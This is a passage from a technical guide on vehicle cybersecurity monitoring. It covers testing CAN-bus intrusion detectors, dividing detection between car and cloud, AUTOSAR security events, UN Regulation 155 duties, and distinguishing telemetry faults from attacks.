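1. **Split the data by drive.** Overlapping windows, like those in the Kia Soul study described earlier, are near-copies of one another, and a random split puts them into both the training data and the test. Ameen and colleagues divided each recording by time before creating windows, which prevents this, but their training and test data still came from the same drives. Assigning whole drives to one side is stricter. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of attacks on internet-connected devices, does this with whole capture files and keeps a random split only to measure how much it inflates the results.

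2. **Hold out a vehicle.** Train without any data from one car, then test on it twice: once without changes, and once after recalibration with its attack-free traffic. The first result shows whether the detector transfers, and the second shows what a manufacturer gains by collecting data for each model.

3. **Fix the threshold beforehand.** Set it on attack-free drives that are in neither the training data nor the test data, together with the window length and any rule for grouping alerts. Then run the test once. With 200 drives of half an hour, for instance, 120 could serve for training, 40 for the threshold and 40 for the test. The 20 test hours can show a false-alarm rate below 0.15 an hour at best, so the report should not promise more.

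4. **Include simple rivals.** Run a timer, a rate limit and a check for unknown identifiers on the same data. If they detect the same attacks, the car does not need the neural network for them.

5. **Report each attack type separately.** Give all four counts of the confusion matrix, the share of attack data, the delay before the first alarm and the false alarms per hour. State whether each attack was real or made by editing a log, and include at least one that changes a value slowly.

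6. **Test the complete system on the intended hardware.** Feed it continuous traffic, including the moments when an attack begins and ends, which Ameen and colleagues left out. Measure decoding time and memory as well as the model's own speed. Moriano and colleagues cite a study that tested three commercial detectors in real vehicles, both parked and moving, and none of the three was effective against the full variety of attacks.

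## Dividing the monitoring between vehicle and cloud

After testing a detector, the manufacturer has to decide where to run it. Software in the vehicle can read every frame within milliseconds, but it has little computing power and receives traffic from only one car. Software in the cloud can compare thousands of cars, search months of history and use larger models. However, the data reaches it late and is usually incomplete.

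Delay alone rules out the cloud for some tasks. In *Blockchain Integration for in-Vehicle CAN Bus Intrusion Detection Systems with ISO/SAE 21434*, Andreica, Musuroi and colleagues sent one byte over 4G from a head unit (the computer behind the dashboard screen) to a cloud server, which took about 107 milliseconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres and its wheel-speed ECU sends ten more frames. The answer must also travel back, and a car in a tunnel may not receive one at all. The car itself should therefore run any check that keeps the brakes from acting on a false speed, and the cloud should search for the same attack in other cars.

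### Three designs

A manufacturer can run the detector in the vehicle and report only its alerts, or upload all the traffic and run the detector in the cloud. In a two-stage design, a detector in the vehicle flags suspicious traffic and uploads it to a second detector in the cloud, which examines it again.

| | Detection on board | Raw data sent up | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Short events | Every frame | Flagged traffic and occasional samples |
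| Without a mobile link | Detection continues | Detection stops | First stage continues |
| Attack that an on-board detector would miss | No trace in the cloud | Cloud may find it, even months later | Cloud may find it if a sample contains it |
| Main cost | Computing in every car | Transmission, storage and cloud computing | Some of each |

In the vehicle, the gateway between the buses is a natural place for a detector that monitors CAN traffic, and *Risk Based Security Monitoring Framework for CAN network* (2026) puts its network detector there. A second kind of detector runs inside an individual ECU and monitors that ECU's software for events such as failed logins.

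### The volume of raw data

Suppose a vehicle's buses carry 2,000 frames a second and the software stores each frame in 16 bytes: 8 for the payload, 4 for the identifier and 4 for the timestamp.

2,000 × 16 × 3,600 = 115,200,000 bytes, or about 115 MB an hour

If 100,000 vehicles each drive for an hour a day, the fleet produces about 11.5 TB of data a day, or 4,200 TB a year.

A single car could probably upload its CAN traffic to the cloud in real time. The stream is 256 kilobits a second, and Andreica and colleagues measured upload rates of 1.12 to 2.96 megabits a second, depending on how much data they sent at once. They concluded that real-time upload is possible, but they measured the link in a laboratory, and a moving car may have a worse connection.

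Monitoring the whole fleet is harder. The slowest model in the study took 172 microseconds per frame on a small cloud server. At that speed, processing the fleet's 720 billion daily frames would take 124 million seconds, so about 1,400 such servers would have to run day and night if each handled one frame at a time.

If each car sends 20 events of 49 bytes a day, the fleet sends 98 MB of event data daily, less than a hundred-thousandth of the raw volume.

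A useful compromise is to upload raw frames only around an alert. The vehicle keeps the last 30 seconds of traffic in a buffer that it overwrites. When the detector raises an alert, the software saves those 30 seconds and the next 30, a total of 1.92 MB. At the earlier target of one false alarm per 1,000 driving hours, the fleet would upload 100 such recordings a day, or 192 MB.

### What a summary leaves out

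Sending summaries uses less data, but different traffic can produce the same summary. Suppose each car sends four statistics on wheel speed every second. These could be the same for a car whose driver accelerates steadily from 48 to 52 km/h and one in which a compromised ECU alternates the reported speed between 48 and 52 km/h from one frame to the next.

| Statistic for one second | Steady acceleration | Alternating values |
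|---|---|---|
| Frames | 100 | 100 |
| Average (km/h) | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum and maximum (km/h) | 48 and 52 | 48 and 52 |
| Largest change between frames (km/h) | 0.04 | 4 |

The first three rows are identical for both cars, so a cloud detector that receives only those statistics cannot distinguish the cars. The fourth statistic distinguishes them but requires the vehicle to send one more number. The vehicle would also have to send either the satellite speed or the largest difference between the two speeds to expose the slow masquerade attack described earlier.

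Summaries may not preserve evidence of attacks that nobody anticipated when choosing the statistics. If a manufacturer also keeps the raw recordings, it can search them for an attack that researchers discover months later. To estimate how much detection is lost by using summaries, a manufacturer can record raw traffic from its test cars, add simulated attacks, and compare the same detector's recall on the full data and on the summaries.

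### Checking flagged traffic again in the cloud

Andreica and colleagues built a two-stage design for the Dacia Duster. A decision tree on the head unit examines each frame's identifier and payload, and the identifiers of the previous four frames. The head unit uploads any sequence that looks like an attack, and the newest version of the detector checks it again in the cloud. A response team then reviews every result. If the attack is new, the team retrains the cloud detector and prepares an update for the cars.

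The researchers' main argument for the second stage is that a car may stay on the road long after its head unit has become too slow for the newest detector. Their timings support this. The model trained on replay attacks against every identifier took 4.5 milliseconds per frame on the head unit, including the time the Android app needed to call it. The Dusters' 12 identifiers produce at most 1,200 frames a second, which leaves 0.83 milliseconds for each. The same model took 0.17 milliseconds on the cloud server.

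The team also tested whether a detector could recognise an attack on one car after learning it from another. They added simulated attacks to traffic from three Dusters and trained the detector on attacks against only one of them. Recall was at least 99% on all three cars for fuzzing, which here means random payloads under genuine identifiers. For replay attacks on every identifier, it was 59% on the car attacked in training and 56% and 54% on the other two. The training data included normal traffic from all three cars, which made the test easier than one on unfamiliar cars.

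A second stage in the cloud can remove false alarms, but it cannot detect an attack that the vehicle never uploaded. If the head unit flags 54% of false frames and the cloud confirms 90% of those, the combined recall is 0.54 × 0.90, or 49%. That figure is per frame, and the head unit has many chances to flag a frame during a long attack.

False alarms are the more immediate problem. On the training car, the replay model flagged 2.2% of normal frames. On a bus carrying 2,000 frames a second, that rate would produce about 157,000 false alarms an hour, so the vehicle would have to group alerts before uploading them. The study did not measure how well the two stages work together.

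The design also uploads random samples of traffic, for example once a month or every 5,000 kilometres, to catch what the head unit misses. Sampling is a reasonable defence for a fleet but a poor one for a single car. Suppose a car drives for 30 hours a month and uploads one random minute. A single ten-minute attack has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in that sample. If the same attack hits 1,000 cars, about six samples should contain part of it.

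### From an alert to a standard event

A modern car contains ECUs from many suppliers, so their alerts need a common format. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, provides one. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) divides the on-board system into four parts:

- A **security sensor** is software that notices something suspicious and reports a security event. It is not a physical sensor such as a radar.
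- The **manager** buffers the events and filters them.
- The **event memory** stores events on the ECU, so that they survive without a network connection.
- The **reporter** collects events from the managers on different ECUs and can pass them to the VSOC.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an attacker adds false 0B0 frames giving its speed as 80 km/h, and the detector in the gateway flags 100 of them in one second. The manager can apply four kinds of filter. A state filter ignores events irrelevant to the ECU's current state, and a sampling filter keeps only some events of a frequent type. A threshold filter forwards events only if they occur more often than a set limit. In this example, an aggregation filter combines the 100 reports into one event with a count of 100.

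AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025) defines the message that the manager sends to the reporter. Its compulsory part has eight bytes, so it fits into one classical CAN frame:

| Byte | Content | Value in the example | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Format version and optional parts | Version 2, all three optional parts present | 27 |
| 1–2 | Manager and sensor numbers | Manager 5, sensor 0 | 01 40 |
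| 3–4 | Event type | A type defined by the manufacturer | 80 01 |
| 5–6 | Count | 100 | 00 64 |
| 7 | Reserved | 0 | 00 |

The optional parts are an eight-byte timestamp, context data, and an authenticator that lets the receiver check who created the event and whether anyone has changed it. Twelve bytes of context data could hold the identifier 0B0, the reported and predicted speeds, and the six bytes of the first suspicious payload. With a 16-byte authenticator and the fields for lengths and version, the event is 49 bytes long.

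Filtering also discards information. The timestamp records only the first occurrence, so 100 alerts in one second and 100 alerts spread over an hour can produce the same event. The manager's "brief" reporting mode drops the context data, so the VSOC would learn that something was wrong with a wheel speed but not which values the frames contained.

The reporter typically adds the vehicle's position before sending the event on. AUTOSAR does not specify the reporter, so this step differs between manufacturers. The format also changes over time, so a developer should check the example above against AUTOSAR's next release. *Release Event R26-11* (2026) gives 3 December 2026 as the scheduled date for presenting that release and lists security among the topics.

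### What the VSOC adds

If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each of the fleet's 100 false alarms a day, the work takes 25 hours, about the full working day of three people. Automatic rules therefore have to compare each event with other information before an analyst sees it.

Other vehicles are the most useful comparison. Suppose 2,000 cars in the fleet share a model and software version, and each drives for an hour a day. Together they should produce about two false alarms a day. If 12 report false wheel speeds on the same day, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of 12 or more false alarms is about one in 700,000 if they are independent.

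But the false alarms may have a common cause. If all 12 cars installed a software update the night before, the update may have changed their normal traffic. The VSOC can check this in the update records, which the individual cars do not have. It can also look for recent workshop visits and newly published flaws in the affected ECU.

An analyst then examines the remaining cases, usually following a playbook, a written procedure for one kind of alert. For the wheel-speed event, the analyst might request the raw recording, compare the wheel speed with the satellite speed, and check whether the extra frames came from the telematics side of the gateway. If the analyst confirms an attack, the manufacturer can block the route at the gateway, revoke a stolen certificate or prepare a software fix.

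### Attacks through the diagnostic protocol

Diagnostic attacks show why some decisions need the cloud even when the vehicle records everything correctly. Workshops use the Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS) protocol to read data from ECUs, test them and install software. An attacker can send the same requests, and a single one may look identical to a workshop's.

Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025), in *From ECU to VSOC*, worked out how a manufacturer could monitor this protocol. In their scheme, the vehicle logs invalid requests, the use of security-critical functions, and messages that take an unexpected route or arrive in an unexpected order. Software then looks for suspicious patterns in the logs, compares them with other records, and watches outside sources for news of flaws and leaks. The researchers give three detailed examples:

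| Attack | What the vehicle logs | How to recognise the attack | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the key that unlocks protected functions | Each failed attempt | Many failures in a short time | Vehicle |
| Reading secret data, such as cryptographic keys | Which data item someone requested, and why the ECU refused if it did | The item is on a list of sensitive ones | Vehicle or VSOC |
| Installing unauthorised software | A hash of the installed data | The hash matches no authorised release | VSOC |

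An attacker may install a genuine but outdated software release with a known flaw. The car may accept it because the manufacturer once signed it. The vehicle security operations centre (VSOC) can detect the downgrade because it has a current list of authorised versions. The researchers consider such a list impossible to maintain in each vehicle.

An attacker may switch an ECU into a privileged diagnostic session, as a mechanic does during a service. The vehicle can log the switch, but only the manufacturer's records show whether the car had an appointment. Some attacks leave no trace in the vehicle. If someone copies an ECU's software and studies it offline, the VSOC may learn of it only from a forum post or a news report.

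Even in the first example, a filter can hide an attack. Suppose the manager forwards failed key attempts only when there are more than five in ten minutes. An attacker who makes four attempts every ten minutes would never exceed that limit, despite making 576 attempts a day. The vehicle can make these attempts visible by also sending one event a day with the total count.

Yekta and colleagues advise against sending complete diagnostic messages to the VSOC. The messages may contain confidential data, and some are several hundred bytes long, which could overload a small ECU. Requests and responses would also arrive as separate events, which the VSOC would have to match. Their scheme instead creates one event from selected fields of the request and response, such as the service number, memory address and reason for a refusal.

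The researchers compared their scheme with 53 attack techniques they had listed earlier and found a way to detect almost all of them, though eavesdropping was an exception. AUTOSAR's standard events from 2024 covered only 13 of 26 diagnostic services, enough to log 20 of the techniques fully and 10 partly. AUTOSAR's *Technical Report on Security Events Specification* (2025) contains a newer list, so these counts may have changed. More importantly, the comparison rests on the researchers' judgement. They did not test the scheme on real vehicles, so it has no measured recall or false-positive rate.

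### What Regulation 155 requires

UNECE's regulation does not require a VSOC or a learned detector, but a manufacturer would struggle to comply without some form of central monitoring. These are the main duties in the current text:

| Paragraph | Applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.7(a) | Vehicle type | "Detect and prevent cyber-attacks against vehicles of the vehicle type" |
| 7.3.7(b) | Vehicle type | "Support the monitoring capability of the vehicle manufacturer" |
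| 7.3.7(c) | Vehicle type | "Provide data forensic capability to enable analysis of attempted or successful cyber-attacks" |
| 7.2.2.4 | Manufacturer's processes | Monitoring "shall be continual" and "include vehicles after first registration" |
| 7.4.1 | Reports to the authority | "at least once a year, or more frequently if relevant" |

Forensic capability means that investigators can later reconstruct what happened, and a 49-byte event may not contain enough information for that. The event records that a false speed appeared, but a raw recording also shows which frames came before it. A manufacturer that chooses on-board detection should therefore consider buffering raw data, even if it rarely uploads it.

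The annual report must cover the results of monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that the countermeasures still work. If the reporting or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management system. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with threats within "a reasonable timeframe" but sets no deadline in hours or days.

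The duties also continue after production ends, until no vehicle of the type is in operation. The manufacturer may go out of business before then. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, in May 2026 Germany asked GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, about the safety of vehicles whose manufacturer has ceased operations.

In the EU, the rules have applied to new types of cars, buses and goods vehicles since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK approval authority VCA, gives 7 July 2026 as the date for existing approvals of small-series and special-purpose vehicles. Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval, so a manufacturer that pays a supplier to run its VSOC remains responsible for the result.

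The current text of UN R155 includes Supplement 3, in force since 10 January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GRVA adopted a draft Supplement 4, which clarifies the regulation's scope and is due for a vote in March 2027. A related proposal from May would exempt some low-risk equipment from further assessment but leave the monitoring paragraphs unchanged.

A manufacturer may hold a certificate for its management system from one authority and vehicle approvals from another. In June 2026, the industry associations OICA and CLEPA also proposed a new paragraph, 7.4.1.1, that would include all of these authorities in the reporting. Five countries instead want one authority to issue both the certificate and the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the minutes, the working group discussed this single-authority rule in September but did not reach consensus.

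### Signing and buffering events

An attacker who controls the telematics unit can forge, change or delete events on their way to the VSOC. The authenticator protects against forgery and changes if the manager on the original ECU computes it and the VSOC checks it. In AUTOSAR's 2025 protocol, the authenticator can be either a message authentication code, which uses a secret key that the car and the VSOC share, or a digital signature, which uses a private key that stays in the car and a public key that anyone may have.

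An attacker who breaks into the VSOC and copies the shared keys can forge events from every car. Digital signatures avoid this because the VSOC needs only public keys, which can't be used to forge events. A typical signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 16 for a shared-key authentication tag, so the example event would grow from 49 to 97 bytes. The mobile link can easily carry that, although a small ECU may lack the computing power to sign every event.

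The authenticator covers the timestamp, but the specification allows the reporter to replace an unreliable timestamp. Replacing it would invalidate the authenticator unless the reporter kept the original value or signed the new version itself. The authenticator does not cover the position, because the reporter adds it later.

Signing does not reveal a deleted event. The eight-byte header has no sequence number, so the developer should put a counter in the context data. If the VSOC receives events 41 and 43, it can tell that event 42 is missing, though the cause could be a communication fault rather than deletion.

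A car without a connection has to store events until it can send them. One megabyte holds about 20,000 events of 49 bytes. An attacker who triggers ten worthless events a second could fill that memory in 34 minutes and perhaps displace an important event. Aggregation prevents this when the events are of the same type, because one event can represent up to 65,535 reports. The manufacturer can also reserve space for severe events. AUTOSAR requires the manager to report an event of its own when its buffers are full or its traffic exceeds the limit, so the VSOC can at least learn that the record is incomplete.

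### The cloud as a target

As the earlier example showed, an attacker with a stolen password could weaken every detector in the fleet through the VSOC. AUTOSAR's reporting modes provide another way to weaken detection, because the software can change them while the car is running. Setting an event type to "off" makes the manager discard those events.

The VSOC can look for cars that send fewer events than usual. If a car normally sends 20 events per driving day and they occur independently, the chance of a driving day with none is about two in a billion. If it normally sends one a month, a day without events is normal, so the car should send a signed daily status message that includes its current threshold and reporting modes. The VSOC should compare these with a separately stored copy of the approved settings, because an attacker who controls the main server could change both the settings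 and any approved copy kept there.

A two-stage design should also prevent the server that receives traffic from sending updates. The response team uses uploaded traffic to develop detectors that may go into every car, so a false upload could affect the whole fleet. A different group should test each new detector on trusted recordings and sign it with a key that the receiving server cannot use.

Andreica and colleagues store incident reports on a blockchain, a shared record in which later changes are easy to detect. Each report from the cloud detector includes a hash of the CAN data, so an investigator can check whether someone has since altered the data. But if an attacker falsified the data before the upload, the hash will match the false version.

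Driverless services give another organisation, the operator, remote access to vehicles. Regulation 155 covers risks from suppliers, but a company operating automated vehicles is the manufacturer's customer, according to a British proposal from April 2026 reported by GlobalAutoRegs. If attackers break into the operator's systems, they might send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. The working group did not discuss the proposal at its September meeting, but invited members to consider a general revision of Annex 5.

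### Location privacy

Event data can reveal where people live and work. A car that sends 20 events a day with exact positions leaves a fairly detailed record of its movements. Removing the owner's name does not make that record anonymous, because where the car is parked every night often identifies a household. The data in the Volkswagen exposure described earlier included home addresses, so identifying households required no inference.

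Paragraph 7.2.2.4(b) of Regulation 155 requires monitoring to respect drivers' and owners' privacy rights, "particularly with respect to consent". It also refers to paragraph 1.3, which in the current text concerns replacement parts. The provision on personal data is in paragraph 1.2, so a reviewer should check both. The regulation leaves the details of data protection to national and regional law.

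The manufacturer can reduce the privacy risk by having cars send their position only with events that need it. A failed diagnostic login probably doesn't, but satellite spoofing does, because several cars reporting the same false shift in one area suggest a transmitter nearby. A position rounded to 0.01 degrees, or about 1.1 kilometres from north to south, may be enough for the first comparison between cars. Each car can keep the exact position in its event memory and release it only if an analyst opens an investigation. The vehicle security operations centre (VSOC) can also store vehicle identities separately from events and delete positions after a fixed period.

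The reports that Andreica and colleagues put on the blockchain can't be deleted, yet they contain the vehicle identification number (VIN), which stays with a car for life. Replacing the number with its hash would offer little protection, because anyone with a list of VINs could hash each one and look for a match. A safer design puts only a random report number on the blockchain and keeps the link to the vehicle in an ordinary database, where the manufacturer can delete it.

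## Telling communication faults from attacks

If an event never reaches the VSOC, an attacker may have deleted it, or the car may have driven into a tunnel. A vehicle-to-cloud communication fault is the loss, delay, duplication, reordering or corruption of telemetry without an attacker. Faults are far more common than attacks and call for repairs or waiting rather than revoking a certificate. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that most studies treat fault diagnosis and attack detection separately, although operators often need both at once.

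The cause of a failure can remain unclear even when it makes the news. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stalled or would not start. Their anti-theft system immobilises the engine if it loses its satellite connection, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of cars suddenly stop working across Russia*. Porsche said it had nothing to do with the failure, while the dealer chain Rolf thought the failure might be intentional, as heise online's *Porsche in Russia* reports. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) mentions no confirmed evidence of a deliberate attack, but says dealers could not rule one out.

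### Faults that resemble attacks

| Fault | What the cloud receives | Attack it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A gap | Suspension, or deleted reports |
| Delay | Old readings | Reports held back, or a false speed |
| Duplication | The same message twice | Replay |
| Reordering | Speeds that jump back and forth | Fabrication |
| Clock error | Messages dated in the past or future | Replay, or forged timestamps |
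| Corrupted values | An odd or impossible speed | False data |
| Failing backend service | Gaps or errors from many cars | Attack on the server |
| Failing sensor | Jumps, noise, an offset or a drift | False data |
| Software update | Values with a new meaning or timing | Masquerade in many cars at once |

A weak signal can make messages late instead of missing, because some protocols resend whatever the network loses. *CICV5G* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a protocol to measure the delay between a test car and a cloud server over 5G. In good coverage, the delay averaged about 18 milliseconds, with a maximum of 694. High delays were up to 180 times as common in weak signal as in strong signal. In the worst areas, the connection sometimes broke, and the time to reconnect appeared in the data as delay.

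Resending also causes duplicates. If the server stores a message but its acknowledgement gets lost, the car sends the message again.

Software that fills a gap in its data with the last value it received can show a stale speed. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes to a halt in two seconds while the network loses five messages sent one second apart. The cloud continues to show 50 km/h after the car has stopped, just as it would if an attacker had falsified the speed. Vehicles can also reuse old values from each other's messages. In *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), a following vehicle that misses a message keeps the last acceleration value it received, which, according to the study, could lead to a collision if the vehicle ahead is braking.

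Failing sensors are harder to tell from attacks because their readings are wrong. Wang and colleagues list short circuits, loose wires and low batteries among the causes, and use the same anomaly types for faults and injected data.

A software update can change the meaning of a signal even when nothing is faulty. Suppose an update changes the wheel-speed factor from 0.01 to 0.015625. The car now sends 50 km/h as 3,200, but a cloud service that still uses the old factor decodes it as 32 km/h. Every updated car then seems to report a false speed. The manufacturer can prevent this by including a version number for the signal definitions in each message.

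### How often gaps occur without an attacker

Suppose 100,000 vehicles are driving, each sends one message a second, and the network loses 2% of messages independently. A run of at least five losses begins when one message arrives and the next five do not:

0.98 × 0.02⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁹

The fleet sends 360 million messages an hour, so about one such run occurs per hour. On this calculation, five-second gaps would be rare enough for an analyst to investigate each one.

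Real losses cluster, because a car behind a hill loses many messages in a row. The Gilbert-Elliott model represents this with a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none does. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) gives the formulas, where p is the chance of moving from good to bad at each message and r the chance of moving back:

average loss L = p / (p + r)

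mean length of a run of losses = 1 / r

The number of runs of at least five is then 360,000,000 × L × r × (1 − r)⁴ per hour. With the average loss still at 2%, the results are:

| Mean run of losses | Gaps of 5 seconds or more, per hour | Gaps of a minute or more, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 (independent losses) | 1.1 | Practically none |
| 2 | 225,000 | Practically none |
| 5 | 590,000 | 3 |
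| 10 | 472,000 | 1,400 |

With a mean run of five, each car has about six five-second gaps every hour, so one such gap is almost no evidence of an attack. The model also leaves out tunnels and underground car parks, which cause much longer gaps.

A developer who tests a detector with artificial losses should check how the test software generates them. In the network emulator that *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* examined, the "loss rate" setting controlled p, the probability that a burst of losses starts, instead of L, the average loss rate. With r, the probability that a burst ends, at 35%, a setting of 1% therefore implied an average loss of 2.78%. An earlier version ignored the clustering of losses.

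Packet loss also varies with place, operator and day. Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, drove a car with two modems, each on a different operator's 5G network, through Danish towns and countryside. At 1 megabit a second on the same rural road, one operator lost 0.02% of the packets sent from the car and the other lost 9.9%. On another day, the second operator lost 0.9%. A VSOC that used one normal loss rate for the whole fleet would investigate many healthy cars in the countryside and might overlook a suspicious gap in a city.

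### Counters and clocks

The most useful evidence is cheap to collect. If the car numbers its messages and records when it created each one, the server can add the arrival time and distinguish several faults. In this invented example, the times are in seconds after noon:

| Counter | Created | Arrived | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.00 | 1.05 | Normal |
| 102 | 2.00 | 2.05 | Normal |
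| 102 | 2.00 | 2.90 | Identical copy, probably resent |
| 104 | 4.00 | 4.06 | Normal, but 103 is missing |
| 103 | 3.00 | 4.90 | Late and out of order |
| 106 | 6.00 | 6.05 | Normal, but 105 is missing |

Without the counter, the speed in message 103 would seem to follow the one in message 104. With it, the server can put the messages back in order and discard the copy, so an ordinary replay is harmless whatever its cause. Two different messages with the same counter need closer investigation. If both have valid signatures, the network cannot have produced them, and the likely causes are a counter that restarted after a reboot or a stolen key.

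A signature also lets the server detect values corrupted in transit. If noise on the link changes a bit, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the message. A false speed with a valid signature was therefore wrong before it left the car.

Timestamps are useful only if the two clocks agree. Suppose the car's clock is 3 seconds fast and each direction takes 0.05 seconds. The car sends a message at 10.00 on its own clock. The server receives it at 7.05, replies at once, and the reply reaches the car at 10.10. The server can estimate the clock difference by averaging the apparent differences in the two directions:

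((7.05 − 10.00) + (7.05 − 10.10)) / 2 = −3.00 seconds

This method assumes that both directions take equally long, which is often wrong where coverage is weak. On the worse rural network, 10% of packets from the car took more than 1.83 seconds, while 90% of packets to the car took 0.035 seconds or less. With delays of 1.83 and 0.035 seconds, the estimate would be off by about 0.9 seconds. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the car's clock from satellite time. A production car can do the same, but an attacker who counterfeits satellite signals may then shift the car's clock as well as its calculated position.

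The vehicle should also record radio signal strength. On the rural route at 4 megabits a second, delay and loss rose sharply once signal strength fell below about −101 dBm. A weak signal would explain a gap in the data that begins at −115 dBm, but not one that begins at −75 dBm.

### The log and the neighbours

If the car keeps its own log, it can upload the missing messages once the connection returns. If message 105 is in the log with a valid signature and an ordinary speed, the car was working normally and the message was lost on the way. This rules out a silenced telemetry program but not a radio jammer, because jamming and poor coverage leave the same log. If the log lacks message 105, the VSOC should check the car for a restart, full memory or tampering.

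Comparison with other vehicles narrows down where the problem arose:

| Which cars have the gap | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One car | Its modem, sensors and software, or a targeted attack |
| Cars in one radio cell, with different software | Coverage, the base station or a jammer |
| Cars with one software version, in many cells | The update, or an attack on that version |
| Nearly the whole fleet | The backend, the network provider or an attack on either |

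The VSOC needs a baseline for this comparison too. If 40 cars share a cell and each has six gaps an hour, about four of them will have a gap in any given minute by chance. If 30 of them have a gap in the same minute, the gaps probably share a cause.

*The Tethys Dataset* (Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues, 2026), for example, examines more than seven years of hourly water meter readings from 24 buildings. It reports 212,002 gaps of up to a day and 3,529 longer ones that affected single meters. On four occasions, at least 90% of the active meters were silent for more than a month. The paper concludes that these four outages, totaling 595 days, must have begun in the shared data path and not in the meters.

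All these comparisons show where a problem began, but not whether anyone caused it deliberately. The Porsche failures affected many cars in several cities within days, which points to a shared cause. But a broken satellite service and a sabotaged one would produce the same pattern.

### Weighing the evidence

An analyst can combine the evidence with the base rate, meaning how common faults and attacks are before anyone looks at the case:

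odds of a fault after the evidence = odds before / how many times likelier the evidence is under an attack

Suppose faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks. A car has a 30-second gap in strong signal while its neighbours have none, and this evidence is 50 times as likely under an attack as under a fault. The odds still favour a fault by 1,000 / 50, or 20 to 1, but the probability of an attack has risen from about 0.1% to 1 / 21, or 4.8%.

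A 4.8% chance of an attack justifies an investigation if missing an attack would cost more than 21 times as much as investigating. Often a simple check can settle the matter first. Suppose the check shows that the uploaded log also lacks the missing messages, which is 100 times as likely under an attack as under a fault. The odds of a fault fall to 20 / 100 = 0.2, so an attack is now five times as likely as a fault.

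This second step is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent for each possible cause. A failing telematics unit might lose its connection where the signal is strong and also fail to write its log. If that makes the missing log only four times as likely under an attack as under a fault, a fault is still favoured 5 to 1. The ratios are also uncertain. A manufacturer can use its test cars to estimate how often faults produce each kind of evidence, as Yekta and colleagues suggest for tuning diagnostic alerts, but it has few real attacks from which to estimate how often attacks do.

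Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, use geometry instead of probabilities. They consider an attacker who tampers with the commands to a machine. A filter estimates the unexplained disturbance and compares it with the disturbances that an attack or a fault could cause:

M = distance from the attack pattern − distance from the fault pattern

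A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M a fault. In the simulation of a system with two quantities, an attack always disturbs them in the ratio 3 to 2 and a fault in the ratio 2 to 5. If both quantities were disturbed by 3, the disturbance would be 0.83 from the attack line and 1.67 from the fault line. M would then be 0.83 − 1.67 = −0.84, which indicates an attack.

According to the study, the test must fail if an attacker can produce exactly the same disturbance as a fault, because M is then zero and the measurements cannot distinguish the two. An attacker could similarly imitate a telemetry fault by dropping a car's messages only where coverage is poor. The test also assumes that a fault and an attack never occur together and that the attacker doesn't alter the sensor readings.

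Software logs may still show whether a problem is a fault or an attack. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines them with measurements in energy systems. Its method starts with the measured quantity in an incident report, traces the program variables that influenced it or depended on it, and compares the logged events along that path with known patterns of faults and attacks. In a car, an analyst could trace a suspicious speed value from the cloud database back through the telematics unit to the braking ECU. The paper tests the method in five case studies, which are too few to estimate an error rate.

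### Missing data

A detector in the cloud needs a rule for handling missing readings, and a poor rule can create false alarms or hide attacks. Repeating the last value produces the stale speeds described earlier. A default such as 0 km/h makes a missing reading look like a parked car. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem with neighbouring vehicles, where a model cannot distinguish "no vehicle there" from "no data" if the software uses the same default value for both.

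Filling the gap with a learned model looks better on a chart but may make detection worse. If a false speed of 80 km/h lasts six seconds and the network loses five of the six messages, a model trained on normal driving will probably fill the gap with values near 50 km/h, and may also pull the surviving reading towards normal. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, call this imputation bias. They add that the edges of a filled block can contain unnatural jumps, which cause false alarms in normal data.

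Their alternative trains the filling model to preserve both the normal pattern and the detector's response to anomalies. On a public dataset of server measurements, this raised the detector's F1 score by 0.338. The benefit disappeared on datasets that consisted mostly of on-off commands, and the researchers did not test an attacker who manipulates the remaining data. Analysts should not treat the filled values as evidence, because the training rewards the model for making anomalies stand out.

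The safest general rule is to leave the value blank, mark it as missing and compute the score from the remaining signals. The detector then needs a separate threshold for incomplete data, because a score based on three wheel speeds is not directly comparable to one based on four.

Cumulative readings can recover part of the data lost in a gap. If the odometer increases by 0.5 kilometres during a 36-second gap, the car's average speed was 50 km/h, although the individual speeds remain unknown. Amaxilatis and colleagues recovered water consumption this way for gaps of up to seven days. They left 24.1% of the hours blank because they had no trustworthy measurement. The method does not help against false wheel speeds if the car calculates its odometer reading from the same wheel sensors.

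The water data also contained a software error that anyone who combines telemetry should look for. The original program added up the readings from all the meters in a building and in effect counted a missing meter as zero. Its totals therefore fell 205,200 times, although a cumulative reading cannot fall. An anomaly detector could have mistaken each fall for tampering.

### Faults in the cloud service

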